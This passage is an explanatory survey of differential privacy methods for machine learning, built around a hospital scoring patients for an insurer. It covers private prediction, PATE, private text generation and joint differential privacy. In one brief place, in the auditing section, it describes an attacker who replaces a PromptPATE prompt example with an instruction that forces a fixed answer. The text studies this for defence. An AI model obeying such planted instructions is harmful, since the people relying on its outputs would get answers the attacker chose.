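NIST published the final version of its guidelines, Special Publication 800-226, in March 2025, and says the changes from the draft made the language more precise. Near and Darais arranged the draft as a pyramid, with ε at the top and the unit of protection just below. Next come the correctness of the algorithms, security, and side channels (accidental leaks, such as through how long a query takes). At the bottom are the assumptions about whom to trust, control of access to the raw data, and how the organisation collects it. A fault on a lower level can undo everything above it. Near and Darais strongly advise using well-tested software libraries, because home-made implementations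 often contain mistakes.

The draft suggests a practical test for the unit of privacy. The evaluator writes down two situations a hostile recipient would want to tell apart, such as "Ana is diabetic in all 20 records" and "Ana is diabetic in none". The stated ε applies directly only if the corresponding datasets are neighbours.

Evaluators should compare values of ε only at the same δ, and organisations should publish their original parameters so that others can redo the conversion. Near and Darais consider δ = 10^−5 reasonable in most conversions. For the hospital, that is half of 1/n and slightly above the limit of 8 in a million that Kasiviswanathan and Smith's theorem requires at ε = 1. VaultGemma's δ is a little larger than 1/n, if its 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences. A mechanism that might publish a random row would be unacceptable at these values. Gaussian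 noise cannot fail in this way, and the draft treats δ as less critical there. The evaluator therefore has to know what kind of mechanism δ comes from before deciding whether it is small enough.

Outsiders usually have to take an organisation's word that it ran the training as described. In October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a system that learns from data on people's devices and lets outsiders verify its privacy guarantees. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) introduced a public database that makes comparison easier by letting organisations describe their deployments and see others' choices.

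### Choosing ε from the risk

A registry can show what is usual, but usual values may be too high. Another approach starts from the harm and works back to ε. Kazan and colleagues extend such a method to guarantees with a δ. In the simpler case of δ = 0, the hospital decides how far a suspicion p may rise, calls that limit q, and solves for

ε = ln[ q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) ].

If a 1% suspicion of diabetes may rise to 10% at most, ε can be as large as 2.4. If a 30% suspicion must not pass 50%, ε has to be 0.85 or less. The hospital needs to calculate this limit for every starting suspicion it thinks plausible and use the smallest.

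Differential privacy limits the absolute change in a risk as well as the relative change. Kazan and colleagues point this out in reply to some critics, who object that ε measures the wrong thing because it limits relative changes, while a person may not mind if a tiny risk triples but will care about a small increase in a risk that is already high. The largest possible absolute rise is (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1), so a hospital that never wants to add more than 10 percentage points to anyone's suspicion needs ε of about 0.4. This meets the objection, but few of the published deployments come near that value.

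A nonzero δ makes the guarantee probable rather than certain. In one example from Kazan and colleagues, a manager has a 50% suspicion that a certain employee complained, then receives a summary of staff feedback with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−7. The suspicion will stay between 48% and 52% with a probability of at least 99%. With δ = 0, it would be certain to stay in that range.

Lu and Sridharan propose setting the noise by a different measure. The designer specifies the sensitive question and the share of records an attacker might already have, then calculates how much the release improves the attacker's guesses about the remaining people on average. This can permit less noise when the realistic attacker is weak. But they prove that a release can do well on this measure without being differentially private, and an average over thousands of patients could look fine even if the release exposed Ana's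 diagnosis. They present the measure as an addition to differential privacy, and the worst-case ε is still the relevant number for someone with an unusual record.

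## Adding noise to each answer instead of to the model

Private training lowers the accuracy of every score the hospital sells. The hospital could instead use private prediction, which means training ordinary models, keeping them on its own computers and randomising each answer before the insurer sees it. Dwork and Feldman proposed this because, for some learning problems, an accurate private model needs far more data than an ordinary one, and because many organisations, such as credit bureaus, never show anyone their models.

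Their definition of a private interface covers the whole exchange of queries and answers. They also give a simpler definition for a single answer, which must satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy with respect to the training data for any query. A hospital that meets the single-answer definition can sell several answers and add up the privacy losses.

Neither definition protects the models themselves. If someone stole them, Ana would have no guarantee, whereas a stolen copy of a privately trained model would reveal no more about her than its ε allows.

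### How separate models vote on one label

Suppose the insurer wants one of two labels for Ben, "high risk" or "not high risk". The basic method of Dwork and Feldman then works as follows:

1. The hospital splits its 50,000 patients at random into 250 groups of 200, with each patient in one group.
2. It trains an ordinary model on each group, without any noise.
3. When Ben's details arrive, it runs all 250 models on them and counts the votes for each label.
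4. It draws a label at random, with probability proportional to exp(ε₀/2 × votes), where ε₀ is the privacy loss it allows for this answer.
5. It releases the label and keeps the counts secret.

Ana's row affects only the model for her group, so changing it can move at most one vote from one label to the other. The gap between the two counts then changes by at most 2, and the odds between the labels change by a factor of at most e^ε₀, which also limits how much the probability of either label can change. This argument doesn't depend on how the models learn, so the hospital can use any kind of model, such as decision trees or neural networks.

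Suppose the vote is 200 to 50 for "high risk". The lead is 150 votes, so the odds in favour of the majority label are e^(75ε₀) to 1. If a total of ε = 1 is split evenly across ten answers, ε₀ is 0.1 and the majority label appears about 99.9% of the time. If the same total is split across 100 answers, ε₀ is 0.01 and it appears only about 68% of the time. Even if the vote were unanimous, the wrong label would then appear about 22% of the time.

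Allowing a small δ helps considerably, because the random privacy losses from many answers partly cancel. The table shows the chance that the hospital releases the majority label after a vote of 200 to 50, with a total ε of 1. For δ above zero, it uses van der Maaten and Hannun's formula for the weight each vote may have.

| Number of answers | δ = 0 | δ = 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.99% |
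| 100 | 68% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 50.2% | 57% |

The hospital could also split its patients into more groups. With 1,000 models and the same 80% agreement, the lead would be 600 votes, and the majority label would appear 95% of the time over 100 answers at δ = 0. But each model would then learn from only 50 patients and make more mistakes. Dwork and Feldman prove that about 6 ln(4/α)/ε₀ models are enough for an error rate of α, if each model's error rate is at most α/4. For a 5% error rate at ε₀ = 0.1, that means 263 models with 190 patients each. At ε₀ = 0.01, it means 2,630 models with 19 patients each, which is far too few to predict illness well. The theorem also assumes that one of the rules the models can learn labels everybody correctly, but no rule predicts future illness without error.

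If the insurer wants a score between 0 and 1 instead of a label, the hospital can average the 250 models' scores and add noise to the average. One patient can shift the average by at most 1/250. The noise has a typical size of about 0.06 at ε₀ = 0.1, which may be tolerable, and about 0.57 at ε₀ = 0.01, which makes the score useless.

The saving in data is clearest for very simple rules, such as one that calls a patient high-risk if their blood pressure is above some cut-off. An ordinary learner needs the same number of examples however finely the hospital measures blood pressure. With δ = 0, a private learner needs a number that grows with the logarithm of the number of possible readings. If a reading can be any real number, no private learner exists, even with a positive δ. Dwork and Feldman's method for cut-off rules makes a single private prediction from a number of examples that doesn't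 depend on how fine the scale is. The result is important in theory, but blood pressure takes only a few hundred values in practice, and the logarithm of a few hundred is small.

### One budget for everyone who might pool answers

Every query goes to all 250 models, so each answer, even one about someone who has never been a patient, uses up some of every patient's privacy budget. The hospital therefore has to decide whose answers to count together against that budget.

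Suppose the hospital sells ten answers to each of 20 insurers and allows ε = 1 per insurer. Each insurer gets the majority label 99.9% of the time. But if all 20 pass their answers to one data broker, the broker holds 200 answers with a combined ε of 20, which gives the patients almost no privacy guarantee. A single insurer could get the same result by opening 20 accounts. To keep ε = 1 across all 200 answers, the hospital would have to set ε₀ = 0.005 per answer, and at δ = 0 the majority label would appear only 59% of the time.

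Dwork and Feldman conclude that single-answer privacy suits services where each user makes few queries and the hospital can assume that users don't share their predictions. The hospital can't assume this of untrusted recipients. A contract could forbid sharing, but the hospital couldn't detect a breach. It therefore needs a single privacy budget for all recipients and has to stop answering when that budget runs out. Honest customers use up the budget as fast as hostile ones do, and a competitor could buy the remaining answers to shut down the service.

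The hospital can at least store its answers and return the same one if the insurer sends exactly the same details again, with no further privacy loss. If it added fresh noise each time, the insurer could repeat the query to work out the true majority and eventually the vote counts. But if the insurer changes Ben's weight by 100 grams, that is a new query, which the hospital must either count toward the privacy loss or refuse.

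### Training a student on the answers

The hospital can avoid the limit if it asks the questions itself. This is how private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE) works, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published in 2017 and improved in 2018. It uses the same split into groups, and the separate models are called teachers. The hospital takes a set of public records without labels, asks the teachers to vote on each one, adds random noise to the vote counts and keeps the label with the highest noisy count. It then trains a new model, the student, on the public records and these labels.

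The student is trained on the noisy labels without access to the patient file. This training is post-processing, so the student is also differentially private, and the hospital can sell unlimited scores from it or publish it. Some of the labels will be wrong, but a student can learn from labels that are mostly right.

The method needs public records that resemble the people the hospital will score, and such records are hard to find in medicine. Dwork and Feldman note that the student's privacy guarantee covers the sensitive dataset but not the public one. If the hospital used old insurance applications as its "public" records, Ben's details might go into the student with no protection.

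PATE also gives a tighter estimate of privacy loss. When 245 of 250 teachers agree, no single patient could have changed the outcome, so the true privacy loss is far below the worst case. PATE counts less privacy loss for such votes, and the 2018 version gives no answer when the vote is too close. But the total then depends on how the votes went, and so on the patients' data. Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Private Prediction* that the resulting ε may itself reveal private information, so the hospital would have to add noise to it before publishing it.

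### Learning from the queries themselves

In *Private Everlasting Prediction*, Naor, Nissim and colleagues (2023) ask whether a service can answer queries indefinitely without training a student. They prove that a service relying only on its original training set needs as much data to do this as a private learner does. Roughly, someone could ask about so many cases that the answers amounted to a model, and that model would be private by post-processing. To use less data, a service has to get new information, which Naor and colleagues take from the queries.

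In each round of their method, the hospital splits its labelled records into groups and trains an ordinary model on each. It answers queries by a private majority vote of the models, which uses little of the privacy budget when they clearly agree. At the end of the round, it privately relabels all the queries it has received so that the labels fit a single rule, and uses them as the labelled records for the next round. With k models, a round can cover roughly k² queries, so each round can start with more data than the last.

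The first round needs enough data to start this growth. Naor and colleagues measure the flexibility of a class of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. The first training set has to grow with the square of the VC dimension, while an ordinary learner's training set grows in proportion to the VC dimension. But the first training set doesn't have to grow with the number of queries. An earlier method by Bassily and colleagues, which answers m queries from the training set alone, needs a training set that grows with the square root of m.

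The service now uses Ben's details as training data for answers about other people, so he needs protection too. The definition therefore covers the queries as well as the training set, and requires that the answers to everyone else's queries reveal little about his. This is joint differential privacy, extended to queries that arrive one at a time and may depend on earlier answers. *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024) restates the requirement for every attacker and any number of rounds. The requirement protects Ben from a second insurer that queries the service later, but not from the insurer that sent in his form, which gets the answer about him directly.

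For a hospital, the method is still theoretical. Its running time can be impractically long except for some simple kinds of rule, such as cut-offs. The answers are accurate only if the queries come from the same population as the training records, and an insurer can send any query. The privacy guarantee still holds when queries are hostile, but the answers may become inaccurate because later rounds use the false queries. Naor and colleagues suggest avoiding this poisoning by learning from fresh unlabelled records instead of the queries. The hospital would then have to keep collecting records, and the people in them would need the same protection.

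### Which approach gives better answers

Van der Maaten and Hannun were the first to compare private prediction with private training in experiments. They tested three ways of training privately. The first adds noise to the finished model. The second, which they call loss perturbation, adds noise to the function that training minimises. The third, DP-SGD, limits each record's influence on every training step and adds noise to the step. They compared these with two private prediction methods, the voting method and a simpler one that trains a single model and adds noise to its outputs.

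Most of the experiments used linear models on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 256 models in the vote. Each experiment was repeated 100 times because the results vary with the noise. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, voting was the most accurate method for small numbers of answers, but loss perturbation overtook it at about 80 answers. At δ = 10^−5, loss perturbation and DP-SGD were at least as accurate as voting for every number of answers. Adding noise to the outputs of a single model did badly throughout.

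The crossover at 80 answers is probably too favourable to voting. In the experiments with δ = 0, van der Maaten and Hannun gave each vote twice the weight that Dwork and Feldman's proof allows. With the correct weight, the crossover would come at about 40 answers. The error seems to come from Dwork and Feldman's paper, which gives the larger weight in its description of the method but uses the smaller one in the proof.

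On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, they compared DP-SGD with a vote among 16 neural networks. At ε = 1, DP-SGD was better once there were about five or more answers. Voting was better only when there were few answers and ε was large. Even at ε = 5, the best private method was at least 30% less accurate than the same network without privacy, which classified 86.6% of the photographs correctly.

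Private training did better against voting as the training dataset grew, because it needs less noise with more data. Voting did relatively well on small datasets, where averaging over many models helps to prevent overfitting. A hospital with 50,000 patients and thousands of scores to sell is well within the range where private training did better.

Van der Maaten and Hannun suspected that voting did worse mainly because their accounting was crude. They counted the worst-case privacy loss for every answer, even when the models nearly all agreed, and suggested PATE's accounting as a remedy. Chadha and colleagues later found that PATE's accounting is also too pessimistic, because the exact loss they calculated for particular sets of votes was clearly lower. But they could do this only for votes they already had, and a guarantee has to cover every possible set of votes, which is too many to check.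 Private training also improved over the same years, so the exact crossover points from 2020 are a poor guide now. The privacy loss from voting still grows with the number of answers, while the loss from private training doesn't.

### What attackers can measure

The bounds on ε are upper limits on how much the answers could leak. Chadha and colleagues measured how much they leak under attack. They built two training sets that differ in one record, sent the same queries to the version of the service built on each, and checked how well an attacker could tell the answers apart. The result is a lower limit on the leakage, because a better attack might find more.

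They tested four systems, all of which take a noisy vote. The attacker could add either an ordinary record or a poisoned one, such as one with a false label. An attacker who controlled the queries asked the same question repeatedly, while one who didn't saw only answers to ordinary queries.

| System | What casts a vote | Leakage with repeated queries | Leakage with ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|---|
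| PATE | A model trained on a random group of records | Lowest of the first three | Negligible |
| CaPC | A model trained on one organisation's own records | Higher than PATE | Higher than PATE |
| PromptPATE | A language model whose prompt contains one record | Close to the maximum | Significant |
| Private-kNN | The label of one record similar to the query | Far below the stated limit | Lower still |

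The differences depend on how easily one record can change a vote. In PromptPATE, each voter is given a single example, so replacing that example can reliably reverse its vote. An attacker can even replace it with an instruction to always give the same answer, which affects every query. In PATE, a record goes to a random group and is one of a few hundred in that group's training data, so replacing it often doesn't change the vote. CaPC lets several organisations, such as hospitals, make predictions together. An organisation's records always train that organisation's model, so an attacker knows which vote to target.

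Private-kNN compares records by lists of numbers that a neural network computes from them. Leakage in the text tasks doubled when the attacker could insert any list of numbers instead of picking a real record from the dataset.

If the hospital sells answers directly, it can't take reassurance from the figures for ordinary queries, because an insurer that buys scores chooses its own queries. The figures are more relevant if the hospital trains a student model, because the hospital then chooses the queries. Chadha and colleagues recommend storing answers to counter an attacker who repeats the same query.

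One answer leaks so little that an audit needs about 100 million trials per query to detect the leak. Retraining 200 or 250 models for each trial would be impossible, so for PATE and CaPC, Chadha and colleagues trained the models fewer times, estimated how the votes vary and simulated the remaining trials. Because the audit relies on this statistical model of the votes, the ranking of the systems is more trustworthy than any single value. Chadha and colleagues also say that the ε values they plot are converted for illustration and aren't valid lower limits.

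### Generating text one token at a time

A language model makes a separate prediction for each token of its reply, so a private 500-token summary of the hospital's patient notes uses as much of the privacy budget as 500 answers. Each prediction is also a choice among tens of thousands of tokens instead of two labels.

Bhusal and colleagues' method for writing synthetic examples, which averages clipped scores from many prompts, belongs to this family. Such methods have a serious problem with computation, because each private note needs its own run of the language model for every token. Using more notes per token limits how much any one of them can influence it. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) reports that the best earlier method, by Amin and colleagues, needs at least 50 to 100 notes per text to produce anything coherent. That method therefore takes about 100 times as much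 computation as ordinary generation.

InvisibleInk reduces this burden with two changes. Most of a token's score is unrelated to any patient. After "the patient was", for example, a language model gives "discharged" a high score because of the general English and hospital jargon it learned in training. The program therefore also runs the model on a prompt without any notes and subtracts those public scores from the private ones. It then clips only the differences, which are about ten times less spread out than the scores themselves, so a much tighter limit distorts them little.

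The second change is to the list of tokens the program may choose from. Ordinary text generation picks from a short list of the most likely tokens, because the tens of thousands of unlikely ones would occasionally produce gibberish. The program can't take that list from the private scores. If a rare drug were on the list only because of Ana's note, the drug's name in the output would reveal with certainty that her note was used. InvisibleInk instead takes the list from the public scores and lengthens it just enough to include every token that one clipped note could have added. This typically adds about ten tokens to a list of 100.

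Vinod and colleagues measure privacy loss by a quantity ρ, which simply adds up over tokens and converts to ε at the end. For a text of at most T tokens, written from B notes with clipping limit C and sampling temperature τ (which sets how random the choice is), it is

ρ = T·C² / (2B²τ²).

ρ doubles if the text is twice as long and falls to a quarter if there are twice as many notes. For a 500-token text written from seven notes at τ = 1 and δ = 10^−6, the usual conversion allows C to be about 0.5 at ε = 10. One note can then raise a token's weight relative to other tokens by about 8%, and all seven together can raise it by about 67%. At ε = 1, one note can raise it by less than 1% and all seven by only 6%, so the text is hardly different from what the language model would have written without the notes.

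The experiments support this. Vinod and colleagues used a language model with 1.1 billion parameters to generate 1,000 synthetic discharge summaries from a database of real ones. They scored the summaries with MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of texts resembles the originals. At ε = 10, InvisibleInk scored about 71–74% with 8 to 16 runs of the model per token, while the method of Amin and colleagues needed 64 to 128 runs to score 70–72%. The language model scored 68.6% without any patient notes, so the real notes added only a few points even at a weak level of privacy. At the strictest level tested, with seven notes per text, the score was 66.9%.

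MAUVE may not capture all of the benefit, since InvisibleInk's summaries also contained more medical terms than the earlier method's. In another test, Vinod and colleagues trained a classifier on 500 synthetic reviews of businesses and used it to sort real reviews into 50 classes. It got 33% right, compared with 29% for a classifier trained on reviews from Amin and colleagues' method. Vinod and colleagues warn that poor text can do well on such a test if it contains the right keywords.

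Each note goes into only one synthetic text, so the guarantee for the whole collection is the same as for a single text. This also means that the hospital could write at most 7,142 texts from 50,000 notes in groups of seven, though it could then use those texts as often as it likes. An assistant that writes a new reply from the same notes for every underwriter has no fixed limit on the number of replies, and the hospital would have to add up the privacy loss over all of them and all the underwriters who might compare them.

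The guarantee also covers single notes, not patients, so it is much weaker for someone like Ana with 20 notes. The hospital also needs access to the model's internal scores, which many commercial services don't provide. If the hospital has enough data and computing power, it may do better to fine-tune a model privately. Ponomareva and colleagues report that private fine-tuning gives the best synthetic text, and treat private generation as the alternative for those without the resources to modify a large model.

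### Less noise for a different guarantee

All these methods add enough noise to hide the most influential record possible. PAC privacy instead bases the noise on how much the output varies between plausible versions of the secret data. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) applied this to classification, and *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) extended it to text.

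Their system makes 128 random selections from a pool of records, with each record in exactly 64 of them. It fine-tunes a small language model, GPT-2, on each selection, then picks one selection at random as the real one and keeps that choice secret. To write a token, the system has an unmodified public model list 200 candidates, and each of the 128 fine-tuned models votes for one. If all the votes match, the token reveals nothing about which selection is real, so the system releases it without noise. Otherwise, it adds noise in proportion to the disagreement. It also tracks what an attacker could have worked out from earlier tokens and adjusts the noise accordingly.

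The guarantee limits the mutual information between the secret and everything released, which measures how much the text reduces an attacker's uncertainty about the secret on average. If each token adds at most b, then T tokens add at most bT. An attacker who guesses whether a given record was in the real selection is right half the time without seeing any text. Seeing the text can raise that success rate by at most √(bT/2). Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani set b = 2^−32, so even after a million tokens the attacker is right at most 51.08% of the time.

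The noise reduces accuracy only a little. At this setting the system kept 74% of the improvement that fine-tuning gives over the public model. PMixED, a differentially private method that pulls each prediction towards a public model, has to divide a fixed budget among all the tokens it will ever release, so its predictions get closer to the public model's as that number grows. With both systems set to the same limit on the success of membership guesses, the PAC-private one kept 98% of the available improvement for anything from 100 to a million tokens. PMixED kept at most 56%, and between 1% and 3% at a million. The paper also reports that the earlier PAC-private system classified 87.79% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly with the same limit of 51.08% after a million queries.

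The two guarantees differ even when they put the same limit on membership guesses. PMixED's guarantee holds for every possible dataset and every output, while the PAC guarantee is an average over the random choice of selection and over the noise. In principle, a system could stay within the PAC budget for a million tokens and still, in about one run out of 3,000, reveal with certainty whether Ana's record was in the real selection. With differential privacy, a hospital would normally insist on a δ far smaller than 1 in 3,000.

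The proof also assumes that the attacker already knows every record in the pool and is unsure only about which selection is real. It therefore limits how well an insurer can tell whether the system used Ana's record, but not how much the insurer can learn from the text about what her record contains. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani tested this with planted records that they forced some of the models to memorise. At a setting where an attacker could do no better than chance at guessing whether the real selection included a planted record, the system still wrote out the memorised text, about equally often whether or not the real model had memorised it. If that text were Ana's diagnosis, the insurer could read it and still not know whether her record was in the half that the hospital used.

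## What a prediction reveals about the person it describes

Neither private training nor private prediction protects Ben. If the insurer sends in his application form, it already has his details, and no method can hide them from it. If Ben instead fills in a questionnaire on the hospital's website and the insurer sees only the result, the hospital can try to keep his answers private, and how well it can do so depends on who reads his score.

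### A guarantee against everyone else

Joint differential privacy applies to systems that produce a separate output for each person. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) introduced it for a service that advises many people at once. In one example, people choose between the beach and the mountains, and their enjoyment depends on their own taste and on how many others go to the same place. Good advice has to depend on a person's taste, so the advice as a whole can't satisfy ordinary differential privacy. Joint differential privacy requires only that one person's taste have little effect on the advice everyone else gets.

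Write M(D)₋ᵢ for all the outputs except person i's. The system M satisfies (ε, δ)-joint differential privacy if, for every person i, every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in that person's data, and every set S of possible outputs to the others,

Pr[M(D)₋ᵢ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′)₋ᵢ ∈ S] + δ.

The limit holds even if all the other people pool what they receive.

The usual way to achieve joint differential privacy is to publish a differentially private message, called the billboard, and let each person's output depend only on that message and their own data. *Private Matchings and Allocations* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2013) proves that the outputs then satisfy joint differential privacy with the same ε and δ as the message. This result is called the billboard lemma. It holds because if Ana's data change, everyone else's data stay the same, so the other people's outputs can change only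 through the billboard. Those outputs are therefore post-processing of a private message.

The billboard lemma applies to a privately trained model. The model is the billboard, and each score is computed from the model and one person's details. If all 50,000 patients looked up their own scores, the full set would satisfy joint differential privacy at ε = 1. *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (2026) applies the lemma to data that people randomise themselves. The system can then choose each person's outcome using their true details and everyone else's randomised ones.

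The lemma is harder to use when people compete for something. Hsu and colleagues study how to allocate goods, such as treatments for a disease. Their system posts a history of prices that nobody pays, and each person uses it to work out which good they get. They prove that the problem has no nearly optimal solution under joint differential privacy when there are only a few copies of each good, because one person's share affects what is left for the others. The hospital avoids this difficulty because scores don't run out.

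### When someone else reads the answer

Suppose a hospital's software gives each patient a copy of their own medical record. No patient's output depends on anyone else's data, so the software satisfies joint differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0, a perfect guarantee. If the hospital sent the same outputs to an insurer, the insurer would have every patient's record.

The definition assumes that each output goes only to the person it is about. Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett (2018) make this assumption explicit in *Truthful Linear Regression*, where an analyst publishes a model and pays people for their data. Each payment depends on what the person reported, and only that person can see the payment. Hsu and colleagues likewise promise a buyer privacy only as long as the buyer doesn't reveal which good they received.

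Joint differential privacy therefore suits film recommendations that appear on the user's own screen, but not scores sold to an insurer. If the insurer bought every other applicant's score, it would learn almost nothing about Ben's answers to the questionnaire, but the definition doesn't limit what the insurer could learn from Ben's own score.

### The price of hiding Ben's details

The hospital could try to give Ben ordinary differential privacy by randomising his answer so that it depends only weakly on his details. Suppose that Ben should get "high risk" and another applicant, Carla, should get "not high risk". Let p be the probability that Ben gets the right answer and q the probability that Carla does. If the answer is ε-private in the details, the probability of "high risk" can differ between the two by a factor of at most e^ε. Carla wrongly gets "high risk" with probability 1 − q,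 so

p ≤ e^ε · (1 − q).

The same argument for "not high risk" gives q ≤ e^ε · (1 − p). Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

(p + q)/2 ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

The average accuracy for these two people can't exceed 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 or 95% at ε = 3, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Randomised response reaches this limit exactly, so no other choice of noise can give a higher average. The hospital can raise accuracy for one of the two, for instance by always answering "high risk", but only by lowering it for the other. Allowing a δ raises the limit by only δ/(1 + e^ε).

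Hsu and colleagues prove the same limit for a whole population. If there are two goods in unlimited supply and each person wants one of them, no system with ordinary differential privacy at ε = 1 can reliably give more than about 73% of people the one they want. A system with joint differential privacy can give everyone the good they want.

Ana's row in the training file raises no such conflict. A good model should hardly change when one row out of 50,000 changes, so hiding the row need not reduce accuracy much. Ben's score, however, is supposed to change when his details do. ε must be at least 4.6 for the answers to be right 99% of the time for both Ben and Carla. Suppose the insurer puts the chance that Ben belongs in the high-risk group at 10%, and the hospital's answers are 95% accurate for both groups. An answer of "high risk" then raises that chance to 68%. The insurer is paying for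 this change in its estimate, so a useful individual prediction must reveal something about its subject.

The limit applies only to details that should change the answer. If Ben's marital status has no bearing on his risk, the hospital can hide it completely without losing any accuracy.

### Recovering hidden votes

Noise that protects the people in the training data can expose more about the person a prediction describes. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack on PATE, which adds noise to the votes of many separately trained models and releases only the winning label. The attacker submits the same person's details repeatedly. The votes stay the same while the noise changes, so the attacker can estimate how the votes were split from how often each label wins.

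Suppose that 250 models vote on two labels and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 40 votes. A vote of 150 to 100 for "high risk" produces that label about 81% of the time, while a vote of 140 to 110 produces it about 70% of the time. An attacker who has collected enough answers can therefore infer the vote from the percentage. When there are more labels, Wang and colleagues use a computer to search for the vote counts that best match the observed frequencies.

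Tests of the attack used votes that PATE's developers had published for images of handwritten digits and house numbers. The attacker stayed within the original work's privacy budgets of ε = 1.97 for the digits and 4.96 for the house numbers. On average, the recovered counts assigned 11% of the digit votes and 5% of the house-number votes to the wrong label.

The way the votes split can reveal facts that the attacker never submitted. Wang and colleagues used a standard dataset of about 41,000 people to train 250 models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They removed the columns on education, then tried to work out from the votes who had a PhD. Each model learned from roughly 130 people, and only about 1% of people in the dataset had a PhD, so each model saw just one or two of them. Models trained on so few examples pick up coincidences, and they later disagree about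 similar people. The attack guessed that a person had a PhD if fewer than 75% of the models agreed on the prediction for that person. In a test group with equal numbers of people with and without PhDs, 75% of these guesses were right. The results were similar when the researchers repeated the attack on 20 people using votes recovered from PATE's noisy answers.

The 75% figure depends on a test group with equal numbers of people with and without PhDs. It means that a PhD holder was about three times as likely as anyone else to be flagged. In the full population, where 1% have a PhD, a flag would raise the probability that someone has one to only about 3%. An attacker with suitable data might do just as well by guessing education directly from the person's remaining details. The experiment is still a warning for medicine, where disagreement among models could point to a rare disease. Wang and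 colleagues expect the attack to become more accurate as the number of models grows.

More noise made it easier to recover the votes. Suppose the vote is 240 to 10. If the noise has a standard deviation of 40, the losing label appears about once in 42,000 answers. An attacker with 10,000 answers will probably never see it, and so can't distinguish this vote from a unanimous one. With a standard deviation of 100, the losing label appears about 5% of the time, and 10,000 answers are enough to estimate the vote to within a few votes. With no noise, the attacker would learn only which label won. Extreme noise does obscure the votes, and Wang and colleagues found that the error in the recovered votes had begun to rise again at a standard deviation of 400.

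PATE's guarantee covers the training records, not the person in the query, so none of this violates it. PATE's accounting doesn't reveal the attack either, because extra noise often made the attack more accurate while lowering the calculated privacy loss.

Storing answers is only a partial defence, because the insurer can get around it by altering Ben's form slightly. Wang and colleagues add that storage is impossible in versions of PATE that keep queries secret from the service. A better defence is to let the insurer query only a student model trained on PATE's labels. The student gives the same answer each time, so repeating a question reveals nothing more.

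### Protecting only part of what Ben submits

Since no method can hide from the insurer the very thing it is paying to learn, the available responses protect something narrower.

| Response | What it limits | What the insurer can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Adding noise to blur similar inputs | How well the answer separates people with similar details | Large differences between people |
| Limiting the effect of marked words | How much those words influence a text | Whatever the unmarked words imply |
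| Asking for fewer details | How much data the service collects | Whatever the answer implies |
| Answering only the person scored | Who sees the answer | Nothing, unless the person shares it |

The definition in *Inference Privacy* takes the first approach, adding a radius α to the usual condition. If two inputs are no further apart than α, the probability of any output can differ between them by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. When the radius is unlimited, this is local differential privacy, and the accuracy limit applies to everyone. A smaller radius gives people who are further apart a weaker guarantee, so predictions can be more accurate. For example, if Ben and Carla are three radii apart, with ε = 1 and δ = 0, the probabilities can differ between them by a factor of up to e^3, and the answers can be up to 95% accurate instead of 73%.

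The hospital can add the noise to Ben's details or to his score. Noise on the details works with any model, and its standard deviation is

σ = α · √(2 · ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

Suppose blood pressure is the only input. To hide differences of up to 10 points at ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 48 points, which would make a reading nearly useless. Even then, the guarantee against distinguishing a reading of 120 from one of 180 weakens to ε = 6 and a δ of about 0.002.

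The hospital can add less noise to the score if it can prove that the score changes slowly as the patient's data change. If one point of blood pressure never moves a score by more than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.1. This is hard to prove for large neural networks, so *Inference Privacy* also tests networks built so that their scores change slowly, which are less accurate even before noise is added.

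The tests used CIFAR-10's small photographs, with ε = 1 and a radius of 0.1:

| Network and noise | Accuracy with almost no noise | Accuracy at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, noise on the image | 95% | 27% |
| Same network, retrained on noisy images | 93% | 67% |
| Slowly changing network, noise on the output | 72% | 61% |

These losses provide very little privacy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, two photographs at this distance might differ by less than half a brightness level in every pixel, which nobody could see. Hiding which of two quite different pictures someone submitted would take a far larger radius, and even at a radius of 0.2 the best of these networks was right only 44% of the time.

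### Limiting the influence of marked words

Suppose the hospital has a language model write a report for the insurer on Ben's knee injury, and his file also mentions treatment for depression. A good report on the knee doesn't depend on the depression, so hiding it need not make the report worse. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, limit how much such details can affect a text:

1. A tagging program marks the sensitive words in the document and sorts them into groups, such as names and dates.
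2. For each new token, the language model runs once on the document without any marked words, and once more for each group with only that group put back.
3. The program blends each group's token probabilities with those from the fully redacted document. It uses as much of the group's version as a preset limit allows.
4. It averages the blends and draws the next token at random.

Adding or removing all the words in one group then changes the probability of any resulting text by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ. With eight groups, the method runs the model nine times per token, though the runs can happen in parallel.

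Thareja and colleagues used the method to rewrite cases from the European Court of Human Rights in which people had marked the sensitive words by hand. Their attacker knew the language model and the rest of the original document, and had to pick the missing words from five options, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The table gives results for the strongest of five attacks. Perplexity measures how poorly each method predicts the original document, so lower is better and 1 would be perfect.

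| Method | Attack success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewriting | 63% | 1.03 |
| Removing the marked words first | 29% | 1.46 |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 27% | 1.46 |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 29% | 1.43 |
| DP-Prompt, an earlier private method | 29% | 8.44 |

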